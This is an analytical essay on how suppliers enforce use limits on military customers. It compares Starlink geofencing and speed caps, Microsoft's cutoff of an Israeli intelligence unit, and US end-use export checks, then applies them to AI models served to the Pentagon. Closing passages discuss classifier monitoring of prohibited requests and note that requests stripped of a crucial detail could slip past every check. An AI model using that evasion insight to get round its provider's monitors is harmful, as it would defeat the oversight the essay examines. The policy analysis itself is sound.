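Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also refer to a milder change, such as the relaxed refusals in Claude Gov. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, so a military that wanted such help would need a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon a model with its "guardrails off". If the model does refuse fewer requests, OpenAI has to rely more on the classifiers to catch prohibited uses.

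### What termination would cost OpenAI

OpenAI says that if the government violated the contract, "we could terminate it", but that it does not expect this to happen. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the 2025 deal, which the February documents amend, as an "other transaction" agreement. OpenAI's right to terminate therefore probably depends on what it negotiated.

OpenAI would also have to be sure that a breach had occurred before terminating the agreement. A commenter on Barak's essay asked whether OpenAI would terminate if it had a 50% chance of losing in court, since it might owe heavy damages if it lost. The agreement's vague wording increases this risk. If the Pentagon used the model to analyze data it had bought about Americans, OpenAI might have to prove that this was "surveillance" and that it was intentional.

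The lost payments would hardly matter to OpenAI. Bulios' *OpenAI’s AWS deal opens a fast lane into the U.S. government* cites an estimate by The Information that the Pentagon contract would bring in a few million dollars over 15 months, and puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at $30 billion.

OpenAI has much more to lose than the Pentagon agreement. On September 10 it announced a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration that gives federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses and half-price usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). It presumably offered these terms to increase its government business. Corporate customers also tend to see government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. Anthropic's blacklisting showed how far the administration might go against a company that resisted it.

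The Pentagon could replace OpenAI more easily than it could replace Claude in early 2026. The Decoder reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, had signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

If OpenAI controls its safety stack as fully as it claims, it could respond to a breach with a measure less drastic than termination. It could block one kind of request or suspend one account while leaving the rest of the service running. For example, it could cut off a strike planner without cutting off an air-defense unit. The Pentagon might tolerate this if the contract had named the forbidden task. In its public answer about what it would do after a breach, OpenAI mentions only termination.

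## Two suppliers that restricted a military customer: SpaceX and Microsoft

SpaceX has limited how Ukraine's army uses its satellite internet service, and in 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit. Both companies cut off part of a service and left the rest running. OpenAI could do the same on the Pentagon's networks if its safety stack works as described. SpaceX objected to offensive use, so its limit came close to a defensive-only one. Microsoft's limit concerned mass surveillance, but the case shows how a supplier can act against a forbidden use without reading its customer's data.

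### SpaceX's objection to offensive use

SpaceX began sending Starlink terminals, the dishes that connect users to its satellites, to Ukraine soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. By February 2023, Ukrainian troops were using the service to find the enemy and aim long-range artillery, and had no viable alternative, according to Fortune (2023). That month Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that the company had never intended the service "to be weaponized" and that Ukrainians had used it in ways no agreement covered.

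IMI's *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* reports that Shotwell later told journalists SpaceX's contract with Ukraine was for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families. She said the company accepted the army's use of Starlink for communications, but had never meant the service for offensive use and had taken steps to limit its use with drones. She declined to say what the steps were.

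Her distinction is hard to apply, because an army's communications include messages that tell an artillery battery where to fire. Starlink's terms of service instead said the service was not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry", according to a press report quoted by the blog Mesazona (2023). Read literally, that excludes a drone that protects a city by ramming incoming drones. SpaceX also did not object to every army's offensive use. GovExec's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* noted that the US Army was using Starlink in experiments aimed at firing on targets faster.

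Ukrainian forces kept using Starlink to fly drones. Three years after Shotwell's statement, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described directing Ukrainian drones as one of Starlink's uses at the front. Either SpaceX's steps were narrow or the Ukrainians found ways around them, and the company has not published enough for outsiders to tell which.

### Coverage, registration and speed

A satellite operator can learn a lot about a terminal without reading its traffic. The network needs a terminal's approximate location to connect it to a passing satellite, and the operator can calculate the terminal's speed from successive positions. Each terminal also needs an account. An internet engineer volunteering in Ukraine told Euromaidan Press, in *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, that SpaceX knows exactly where the terminals are and keeps the accounts in a database.

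SpaceX can therefore refuse service in chosen areas, a practice called geofencing. The press report *Russian drones use Starlink* says the company does this. It also says Elon Musk stated in February 2024 that the satellites would not connect terminals in Russia. Geofencing works well along a border but badly along a front line, where both armies need coverage in nearly the same places. From 2024, Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine were reportedly using terminals that middlemen had imported through other countries and registered to front men.

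SpaceX can also serve only the terminals on an approved list, or disconnect any terminal that moves too fast. These controls restrict who may connect and what kind of vehicle may carry a terminal, regardless of what the user is trying to do.

### What happened off Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats relied on Starlink and lost their connection on the way. A year later Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack.

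Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction, and *The Washington Post* amended the excerpt it had published. According to the corrected account, SpaceX had set the boundary before the attack, and the Ukrainians wrongly believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea.

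The two versions describe different kinds of enforcement. To switch off a weapon during an attack, a supplier has to notice the attack, judge it and act within hours. If the supplier never offers service in the area, it doesn't have to notice the attack, because the boat loses its link at the boundary. But a customer that doesn't know where the boundary is can't plan around it, so the limit makes the attack fail without deterring it.

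The boundary also did not separate attack from defense. The fleet had been firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Sevastopol is in territory that most governments regard as Ukrainian, so a strike on the fleet there could count as defensive. Musk said he was worried about escalation, which is a reasonable concern, but a defensive strike can also risk escalation.

The correction also does not establish whether SpaceX ever withdrew coverage that Ukrainian troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told staff to cut service in parts of southern Ukraine, including around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Reuters cited people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

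### Who decides under Starshield

SpaceX also pressed the US government to pay more of the cost of Starlink service in Ukraine, according to a case study by Harvard's Belfer Center. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for the service but did not disclose the terms. That September Musk wrote that Starlink should remain civilian, and that the US government would own and control Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted military service.

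This made the limit depend on which product was used instead of whether the use was offensive or defensive. Weapons would use the military service, and the US government would decide which uses to allow on it. SpaceX no longer had to judge individual Ukrainian operations, at least in principle, but it had also given up the authority to do so.

### The speed limits of 2026

By the end of 2025, Russian forces had fitted Starlink antennas to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometers behind the lines. They used these drones to attack trains, airfields and the highway that supplies Ukrainian troops in the Donbas, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). On January 29, 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his ministry was working with SpaceX on the problem.

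Within days, Starlink was cutting off terminals that moved too fast. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* gives the limit as 75 kilometers per hour, while Meduza gives 90. The measure made sense because Russian drones flew faster than Ukrainian ones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, stressed that it was an emergency measure taken at Ukraine's request and that a better solution would replace it (Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*).

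The replacement was a "whitelist" of terminals that Ukraine had verified. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian command had suffered and that assaults had fallen in some areas after SpaceX blocked the other terminals. The source had an interest in saying so. Russian soldiers had been using Starlink for about two years, and SpaceX could presumably see every one of their terminals on a map, but it had no reliable way to tell which army held a terminal until Ukraine supplied one.

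A speed limit also affected Ukraine's own drones. On October 14 Beskrestnov reported that their Starshield terminals had stopped working above 100 miles (160 kilometers) per hour. The armed forces had received no warning, and the change disrupted several missions (The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026)). The defense ministry contacted SpaceX, the United States and NATO partners and began checking its backup channels, according to NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026).

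Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". But he denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield, which he said were up to the US government (Cook 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). The 161 km/h cap on Starshield ended after ten days, and nobody in Washington would say who had ordered it (Zoria 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*). When the cap returned in November, SpaceX instead told Ukraine that there were no restrictions, only a technical problem. President Volodymyr Zelensky said he did not believe this.

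The speed cap is a poor way to discourage attacks. Ukraine uses Starshield both for interceptors that ram Russian attack drones and for strike drones that hit depots and command posts up to 200 kilometers (125 miles) beyond the front. Cook reports that the cap halved the speed of some of the most-used drones. A strike drone covers 200 kilometers in about 38 minutes at 320 kilometers per hour and in 75 minutes at half that speed. The longer flight matters little against a fixed target such as a depot.

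An interceptor flying at 160 kilometers per hour is slower than even the older propeller-driven Shaheds, which fly at about 180, and has little chance of catching a jet-powered drone. Zelensky complained that the limits hampered the interception of Russian drones (Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026)). Nobody has published a reason for the cap, so it may not have been meant to separate defense from attack, but if it was, it hindered defense more than attack.

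SpaceX has the data for a better rule, which would let approved terminals move at any speed over territory Ukraine holds and disconnect fast-moving ones beyond the front line. Interceptors over Kyiv would stay connected while drones flying to Russian depots would be cut off. A crew on the Ukrainian side could still direct artillery over Starlink, and somebody would have to redraw the boundary whenever the front moved, but SpaceX could enforce the rule without asking users their purpose.

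### Phone calls in a Dutch data center

Microsoft had no such map. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, is roughly comparable to the NSA and used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

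+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the plan to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, although the documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

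Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance. Under a defensive-only limit, Unit 8200 could have cited this defensive use to justify the whole archive. Microsoft's rule was easier to apply because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians for any purpose.

Microsoft said it had not known about the calls and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It also said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. One intelligence source thought executives at the company's Israeli subsidiary could have guessed, because the unit had told them that the files were audio and that it was running out of server space.

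### What Microsoft could learn without reading the files

Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it said it had no evidence of a breach (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defense ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied. But the phone calls were in Microsoft's own data center, and the review still missed them.

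After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the result to employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had not accessed the customer's content at any point. The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

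Such records can confirm an allegation but would seldom prompt one. An invoice for thousands of terabytes of storage in the Netherlands could be for a phone-call archive, satellite pictures or backups of ordinary office files. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored (JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government*). Once newspapers had reported the allegation that the files were phone calls, investigators could look for matching invoices and emails. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

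Microsoft also acted before it could prove a breach in court. It disabled the services during the review and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. A supplier that runs the service can put the burden of proof on the customer in this way, unless it has to keep performing the contract during a dispute, as most Pentagon contractors do.

### Where the data went

Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept supplying the defense ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. The employee group No Azure for Apartheid called the decision unprecedented, but said Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services" for one unit (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

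The archive had probably been moved before Microsoft's cutoff, which came seven weeks after the August report. Sources told *The Guardian* that it held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the report. The unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army provided comment to CBS News. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data beforehand and that the cutoff had not damaged their operations. The officials would have been unlikely to admit damage, but a successful transfer would make their statement plausible.

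Amazon probably could not have done what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google hold Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Israel awarded in 2021. Leaked Israeli documents indicate that the contract forbids both companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy penalties if they do (The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*). Israeli officials wanted to prevent the companies from cutting off service under pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts. Accepting the terms reportedly helped the two companies beat Microsoft to the contract. Google disputes this description of the terms, and Amazon says it has no "visibility into" its customers' workloads. The reported terms are a foreign counterpart to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" language, and Israel secured them years before Microsoft restricted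 its services.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left after an internal investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters suspected the local office of not being open about how the defense ministry used Microsoft's systems, and that the inquiry had spread to other units. Defense units had meanwhile moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

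Microsoft also published a final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the Israeli news site Ynet (2026) covered in June. The account reports no further breaches. In it, Microsoft promises stricter review before national security contracts, periodic checks on how such projects have changed, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft also says it will re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. This last step may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance might know exactly what a customer was doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

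None of the steps Microsoft promised would let it see what a customer stores, so it will still depend on someone reporting misuse, though that person may now be an employee instead of a journalist. The digital rights group EFF and four other organizations asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with Ireland's data protection regulator (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*).

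### Exposure by outsiders

Leaks and press reports exposed prohibited uses of Microsoft's services that its contract terms and first review had not revealed. Outsiders also supplied much of the evidence about Russia's use of Starlink. For example, Ukrainian forces found terminals in drones they had shot down.

This kind of detection has serious drawbacks for a supplier. It is slow, since Unit 8200 had been using Azure for about three years before the August report. It depends on people willing to take a personal risk, and they are more likely to take it to expose the surveillance of an entire population than to expose an air-defense program that has begun to plan strikes. The customer also learns of the report when the supplier does, and Unit 8200 used that warning to move its data.

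Prohibited use of an AI model is harder to expose than prohibited use of satellite terminals or phone archives. If a downed drone contains a satellite terminal, SpaceX can look up its serial number, but a bomb leaves no trace of the model that ranked the target. Someone inside the military or the integrator would have to reveal that the model was used, and in the United States a person who leaks classified information can go to prison.

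A supplier can still make outside exposure more useful by publishing exactly what a customer may do, so that journalists and soldiers can recognize a breach. Reporters could show that the archive broke Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance because the rule was public. If the rule had been in a secret contract annex, the sources in Unit 8200 could not have compared their work with it.

### Why the two companies could act

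SpaceX had power over Ukraine because its army could not replace Starlink. The terminals are useless without the satellites, and SpaceX could change the service overnight. But the same dependence made each restriction dangerous, since troops who lose their connection in battle may die. That danger gave SpaceX a good reason to want a government to make the decisions.

Microsoft's position was almost the reverse of SpaceX's. Israel could move the archive to another cloud, so the cutoff put few people at risk but also changed little in Gaza or the West Bank. Microsoft could also afford it. In its own documents, the company had valued the partnership with Unit 8200 at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, while its total revenue was more than $280 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone. The decision did end Microsoft's own part in the archive, which counts as success if a supplier's aim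 is only to keep its product out of a use it rejects.

Both companies were restricting a foreign government. Israel could switch suppliers but could not blacklist Microsoft across the American economy, and Ukraine could not punish SpaceX. When the customer was the US government, SpaceX handed over control. An American AI provider that restricts the Pentagon, as Anthropic did, is dealing with a government that is both its customer and its regulator and that may retaliate. Berger expects that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies will avoid depending on them.

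### How much carries over to AI models

An AI provider's ability to enforce a limit depends mostly on where the model runs. The table compares what SpaceX and Microsoft relied on with the three usual arrangements.

| What the supplier used | Model in the provider's cloud | Model in a classified cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of users | Provider approves accounts | Customer or integrator manages accounts | Nothing |
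| Location and speed | Only what the requests contain | Customer's own records | Nothing |
| Business records | Volume, times and services for each account | Perhaps totals from the cloud host or integrator | Nothing, apart from any support work |
| Outside exposure | Possible | Possible, but leakers risk prison | Possible |
| Partial cutoff | Provider suspends an account or a function | Customer or host must cooperate | Nothing, apart from updates and support |

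A provider that serves the model from its own cloud is better placed than Microsoft was, because it may be able to read the customer's requests. Microsoft had promised not to read its customer's files. Usage records alone could also help. An account for defending a base against drones should be busy when drones attack and fairly quiet otherwise, so heavy use throughout the week would be a reason to ask the customer why. The provider could also copy SpaceX's use of location by requiring the integrator to include each target's coordinates and type in the request, and blocking requests for targets outside the agreed area. This works only if the integrator sends the true coordinates, because the model can't measure a target's position itself, as SpaceX's network does with a terminal's.

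The services Microsoft disabled included AI services. The case shows that a provider can switch off AI for one military unit while still supplying the rest of a defense ministry, at least when the customer is foreign and the service runs in an ordinary commercial data center.

Starshield is the closest parallel to an AI model on a classified cloud. The government decides what the service allows, and the supplier may be unable or unwilling to explain a restriction to the people it affects. But SpaceX operates the satellites, while Anthropic had no remote access to the Claude models on the Pentagon's networks. Some business records might still be available. A cloud host that bills by use would know if one command sent ten times as many requests in March as in February, and a provider could ask for such totals in its contract without seeing any classified prompts. A sudden rise, like an invoice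 for storage in the Netherlands, would be too ambiguous to prove a breach, but the provider would know when to ask questions.

With downloaded weights, the provider would depend entirely on outside exposure, as Meta did with Llama.

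## Export-control end-use checks: how governments police a stated purpose

When the US government sells a missile, the buyer agrees to let American officials inspect it, so the government can find out what has become of it without relying on a leak. The State Department's Blue Lantern program carries out these end-use checks on weapons that American companies sell abroad. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program checks weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments, and the Commerce Department checks dual-use goods such as machine tools and computer chips. These programs have inspectors and legal powers that no AI company has, but they are still much better at finding out where an item is than how the buyer uses it.

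### From the buyer's promise to the penalty

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a foreign factory that makes car parts. The same tool could make missile parts, so the Commerce Department may require a license and a signed statement of who will use the tool and for what. Officials can refuse the license or attach conditions, such as keeping the tool in a named building. The State Department requires a similar certificate for much military equipment, and sometimes the buyer's government must sign it too.

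Before deciding on the license, the department can send an official to see whether the factory exists and plausibly makes car parts. After delivery, an official can return to find the tool, compare its serial number with the shipping records and ask what it has been making. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes three ratings. A check is "favorable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or unauthorized use, and "unverified" if the official cannot complete it, perhaps because the company will not cooperate or is not at its stated address.

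The unverified rating lets the department put a company on a public list without proving a violation. Being listed makes it harder for American firms to supply the company. In October 2022 the department announced that it would list companies whose governments blocked a check for 60 days, and might cut them off from most American technology after another 60 days. China, which had long delayed such visits, then allowed a number of them. That December the department took about two dozen Chinese companies off the list.

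Sellers also face fines and prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for supplying chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted parties in China.

When the buyer is a government, the main sanction is to stop selling to it. The Arms Export Control Act bars further sales to a government once the president or Congress determines that it has substantially violated the Act's terms. But the U.S. government is reluctant to stop selling to allies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 12 suspected violations by foreign governments and found that U.S. officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those governments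 while the incidents were under investigation (*U.S. Arms Transfers*, 2025).

### How much the programs check

Every weapons export that the State Department licenses is subject to Blue Lantern, under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*. In practice, the department checks a few hundred a year. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarizes the program's official results for fiscal year 2025, and Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* gives the value of the sales. The table compares these figures with those for the other two programs.

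| Program | What it covers | Checks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | Commercial arms sales, $226.8 billion authorized in fiscal 2025 | More than 390 begun and 350 closed in fiscal 2025 | 27% unfavorable |
| Golden Sentry | Government-to-government transfers, about $104 billion in fiscal 2025 | Yearly count of sensitive items; at least one observation of other items each quarter in each country | No comparable rate; 158 possible violations on file in February 2025 |
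| Commerce Department | Dual-use goods, with about 30,500 license applications in 2025, plus goods that need no license | 1,840 in fiscal 2025, of which 54 took place before shipment | 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified among 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 |

Axios (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. According to Mondaq, the department had 25 by the time of its fiscal 2027 budget request, which would raise the number to more than 65. At one point a single officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia, a region central to AI chip smuggling (Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*).

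Blue Lantern relies on diplomats at American embassies, and the State Department Office of Inspector General found that they had no standard training program for the work. Golden Sentry uses military staff at the embassies, who must also manage arms transfers and maintain good relations with the buyer. GAO reports that some of them might not tell the State Department about badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting those relations.

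### Why an unfavorable rate is not a rate of misuse

According to Jensen, the State Department stresses that Blue Lantern checks the transactions most at risk, not a random sample. Its 27% figure therefore does not mean that buyers misuse 27% of American weapons. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that officials consider 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer or a request for especially sensitive equipment. They also compare the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities.

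Suppose buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments. Officials check the 200 that look most suspicious, including 54 of the diverted ones. The unfavorable rate is then 27%, although buyers diverted only 1% of all shipments. If officials got better at choosing which shipments to check, the unfavorable rate would rise even if buyers' behavior stayed the same.

A check can also have an unfavorable result without any misuse. The most common reason in fiscal 2025 was refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases officials had damaging information about a foreign company or considered it unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm that the company had ordered or received the goods. In nine cases they could not confirm that the company existed, and in five they found insecure storage. Officials can reach most of these findings without learning anything about how the buyer uses a weapon.

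The regional rates are even less informative because they are based on so few checks. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable share rose from 16.7% to 50% in one year, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16.

### What checking 1% of shipments achieves

The Commerce Department checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. If officials checked exactly 1% of shipments at random, each diverted shipment would have a 99% chance of escaping a check. A buyer who diverted 50 shipments would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of facing at least one check.

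An official who checks a diverted shipment may miss the diversion if, for example, the factory borrows a similar machine for the day of the visit. The last column of the table shows the figures for a case where officials recognize only half of the diverted shipments they check.

| Shipments diverted | Chance of at least one check | Chance of detection if officials recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
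| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

Random checks are thus fairly good at catching a large smuggling operation but nearly useless against a buyer who needs only one machine. Targeting the checks helps a lot. If officials could check 5% of a smuggler's shipments instead of 1%, their chance of checking at least one of 50 diverted shipments would rise to 92%.

The Commerce Department has not chosen end-use checks very systematically. Its inspector general found that the specialists who select checks searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at transactions 12 months old and another at transactions up to five years old, and most did not know or use the department's main targeting guide. Staff also failed to open the required investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks, and they put one party from an unverified check on the internal watch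 list almost two years late.

More checks or better targeting do little if the inspector cannot recognize the violation, because each check then has almost no chance of detecting it. For example, a factory that makes missile parts at night can show an inspector its machine tool in the morning, in the right building and with the right serial number.

### Golden Sentry and the jeeps in Guatemala

Since 1996 American law has required a monitoring program that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that foreign governments use American weapons for the purposes they were provided for. The Pentagon set up Golden Sentry to meet this requirement, but officials told GAO they had not designed it to verify how the weapons are used. It checks whether a government still has the equipment and is keeping it secure.

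For sensitive items, such as Harpoon missiles and certain night vision devices, embassy staff read every serial number once a year and inspect the storage site. For everything else, they need to observe only one item or group of items per quarter. In one such check in Central America, staff looked at a social media post showing an American-supplied airplane with a load of COVID-19 vaccines. In another, they watched five helicopters fly in an Independence Day celebration.

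A case in Guatemala shows what this kind of monitoring can miss. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave the country 220 jeeps for joint police and army task forces fighting drug trafficking in border areas. On August 31, 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would end the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission that was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters. The Pentagon regarded this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official replied that the jeeps had orders to "protect different justice and security entities".

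American officials reviewed at least four more allegations about the jeeps, including one about a patrol at a university whose students had protested against Morales. In February 2019 the Pentagon stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. It also kept another 38 jeeps in storage, but had no authority to take back the ones it had delivered.

The jeeps fell outside Golden Sentry because they came under a separate counter-narcotics law, but Pentagon officials told GAO that their response would have been the same if the program had covered the jeeps. A yearly count would probably have found the jeeps in the Guatemalan government's possession, where they were supposed to be. The misuse was noticed because armed vehicles are easy to see, especially from an embassy.

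The Pentagon defends Golden Sentry's limits by saying that its inspectors are unlikely to see misuse because they do not accompany foreign forces on operations, and that a report from a third party is more likely to reveal it. It also relies on the buyer's promises and interest in future sales. This reasoning is fair, but third-party reports help only if someone follows them up. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department investigated a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how buyers use the equipment. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still working with the State Department on a study, according to GAO.

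Checks on location, by contrast, improve when a government spends more on them. The Intercept (2025) reported that Pentagon auditors first criticized the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let foreign forces in dangerous areas count their own weapons and report the results. This resembles leaving an AI model's logs with the customer, except that American officials can visit later and check the report against the weapons' serial numbers.

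### Self-defense as a condition of sale

American arms law contains something close to a defensive-only limit. If a transfer agreement does not specify what a government may do with a weapon, the Arms Export Control Act limits the weapon's use to a list of purposes that includes internal security and "legitimate self-defense".

Israel tested this limit in June 1981, when it used American F-16s to bomb a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel called the raid self-defense because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that a substantial violation might have occurred and held up deliveries of more F-16s. It resumed them that summer without deciding whether the raid had been defensive. The United States knew which aircraft Israel had used and what they had hit, so better monitoring would not have helped. To enforce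 the limit, the administration would have had to decide what counted as self-defense and then punish an ally for going beyond it.

Two cases in GAO's 2025 report show how an agreement's wording can affect its enforcement. In one, the Pentagon reported that a foreign government might be using an American aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department found no violation because the agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. In the other, a government had moved American fighter jets to bases that the United States had not approved, and the State Department confirmed a violation. An official can check whether an airfield is on the approved list without asking why the jets are there.

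### US controls on AI chips and model weights

The Commerce Department requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. It has changed its mind several times about how strict to be. In 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, which exporters had been able to send to China without a license. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the more powerful H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

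No general license requirement appears to be in force for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but not for open-weight models. It would also have required them for advanced chips in much of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the department reminded exporters that the older chip controls still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier. Even without a general requirement, the government can restrict a particular model, as it did with Mythos 5 in June 2026.

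Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review* explains that the department has instead put more weight on what the seller knows. Under a May 2025 policy statement, a company may need a license to supply chips if it knows that someone will use them to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Like other limits on intended use, this one depends on what the buyer tells the seller.

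Even checking where the chips are has proved difficult. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. This could reveal that a chip meant for Malaysia was in China, but not what a chip that stayed in Malaysia was being used for, such as training a targeting model instead of a weather model.

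The Commerce Department has taken some steps toward checking AI use. In 2024 it opened its program for trusted buyers to foreign data centers, which can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment if they accept conditions that include on-site reviews. The same year it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Under this proposal, which the department does not appear to have adopted, suppliers would have reported on use from their own records. But it concerned foreigners training new models, not armies using finished ones.

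### What an AI company could copy

Counting items does not work for a model's files, because a customer that copies a model still has the original to show an inspector, whereas a government that gives away a missile has one fewer. A provider's staff could confirm that an approved server holds the approved version, but not that nobody has copied it elsewhere.

A provider that hosts the model itself can do much better than an export inspector, because it can examine every request instead of 1% of shipments. If a classifier's misses were independent, even one that recognized only one forbidden request in ten would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. But if every request lacks the same crucial detail, the classifier may miss all 50, just as the inspector misses the missile parts on every visit.

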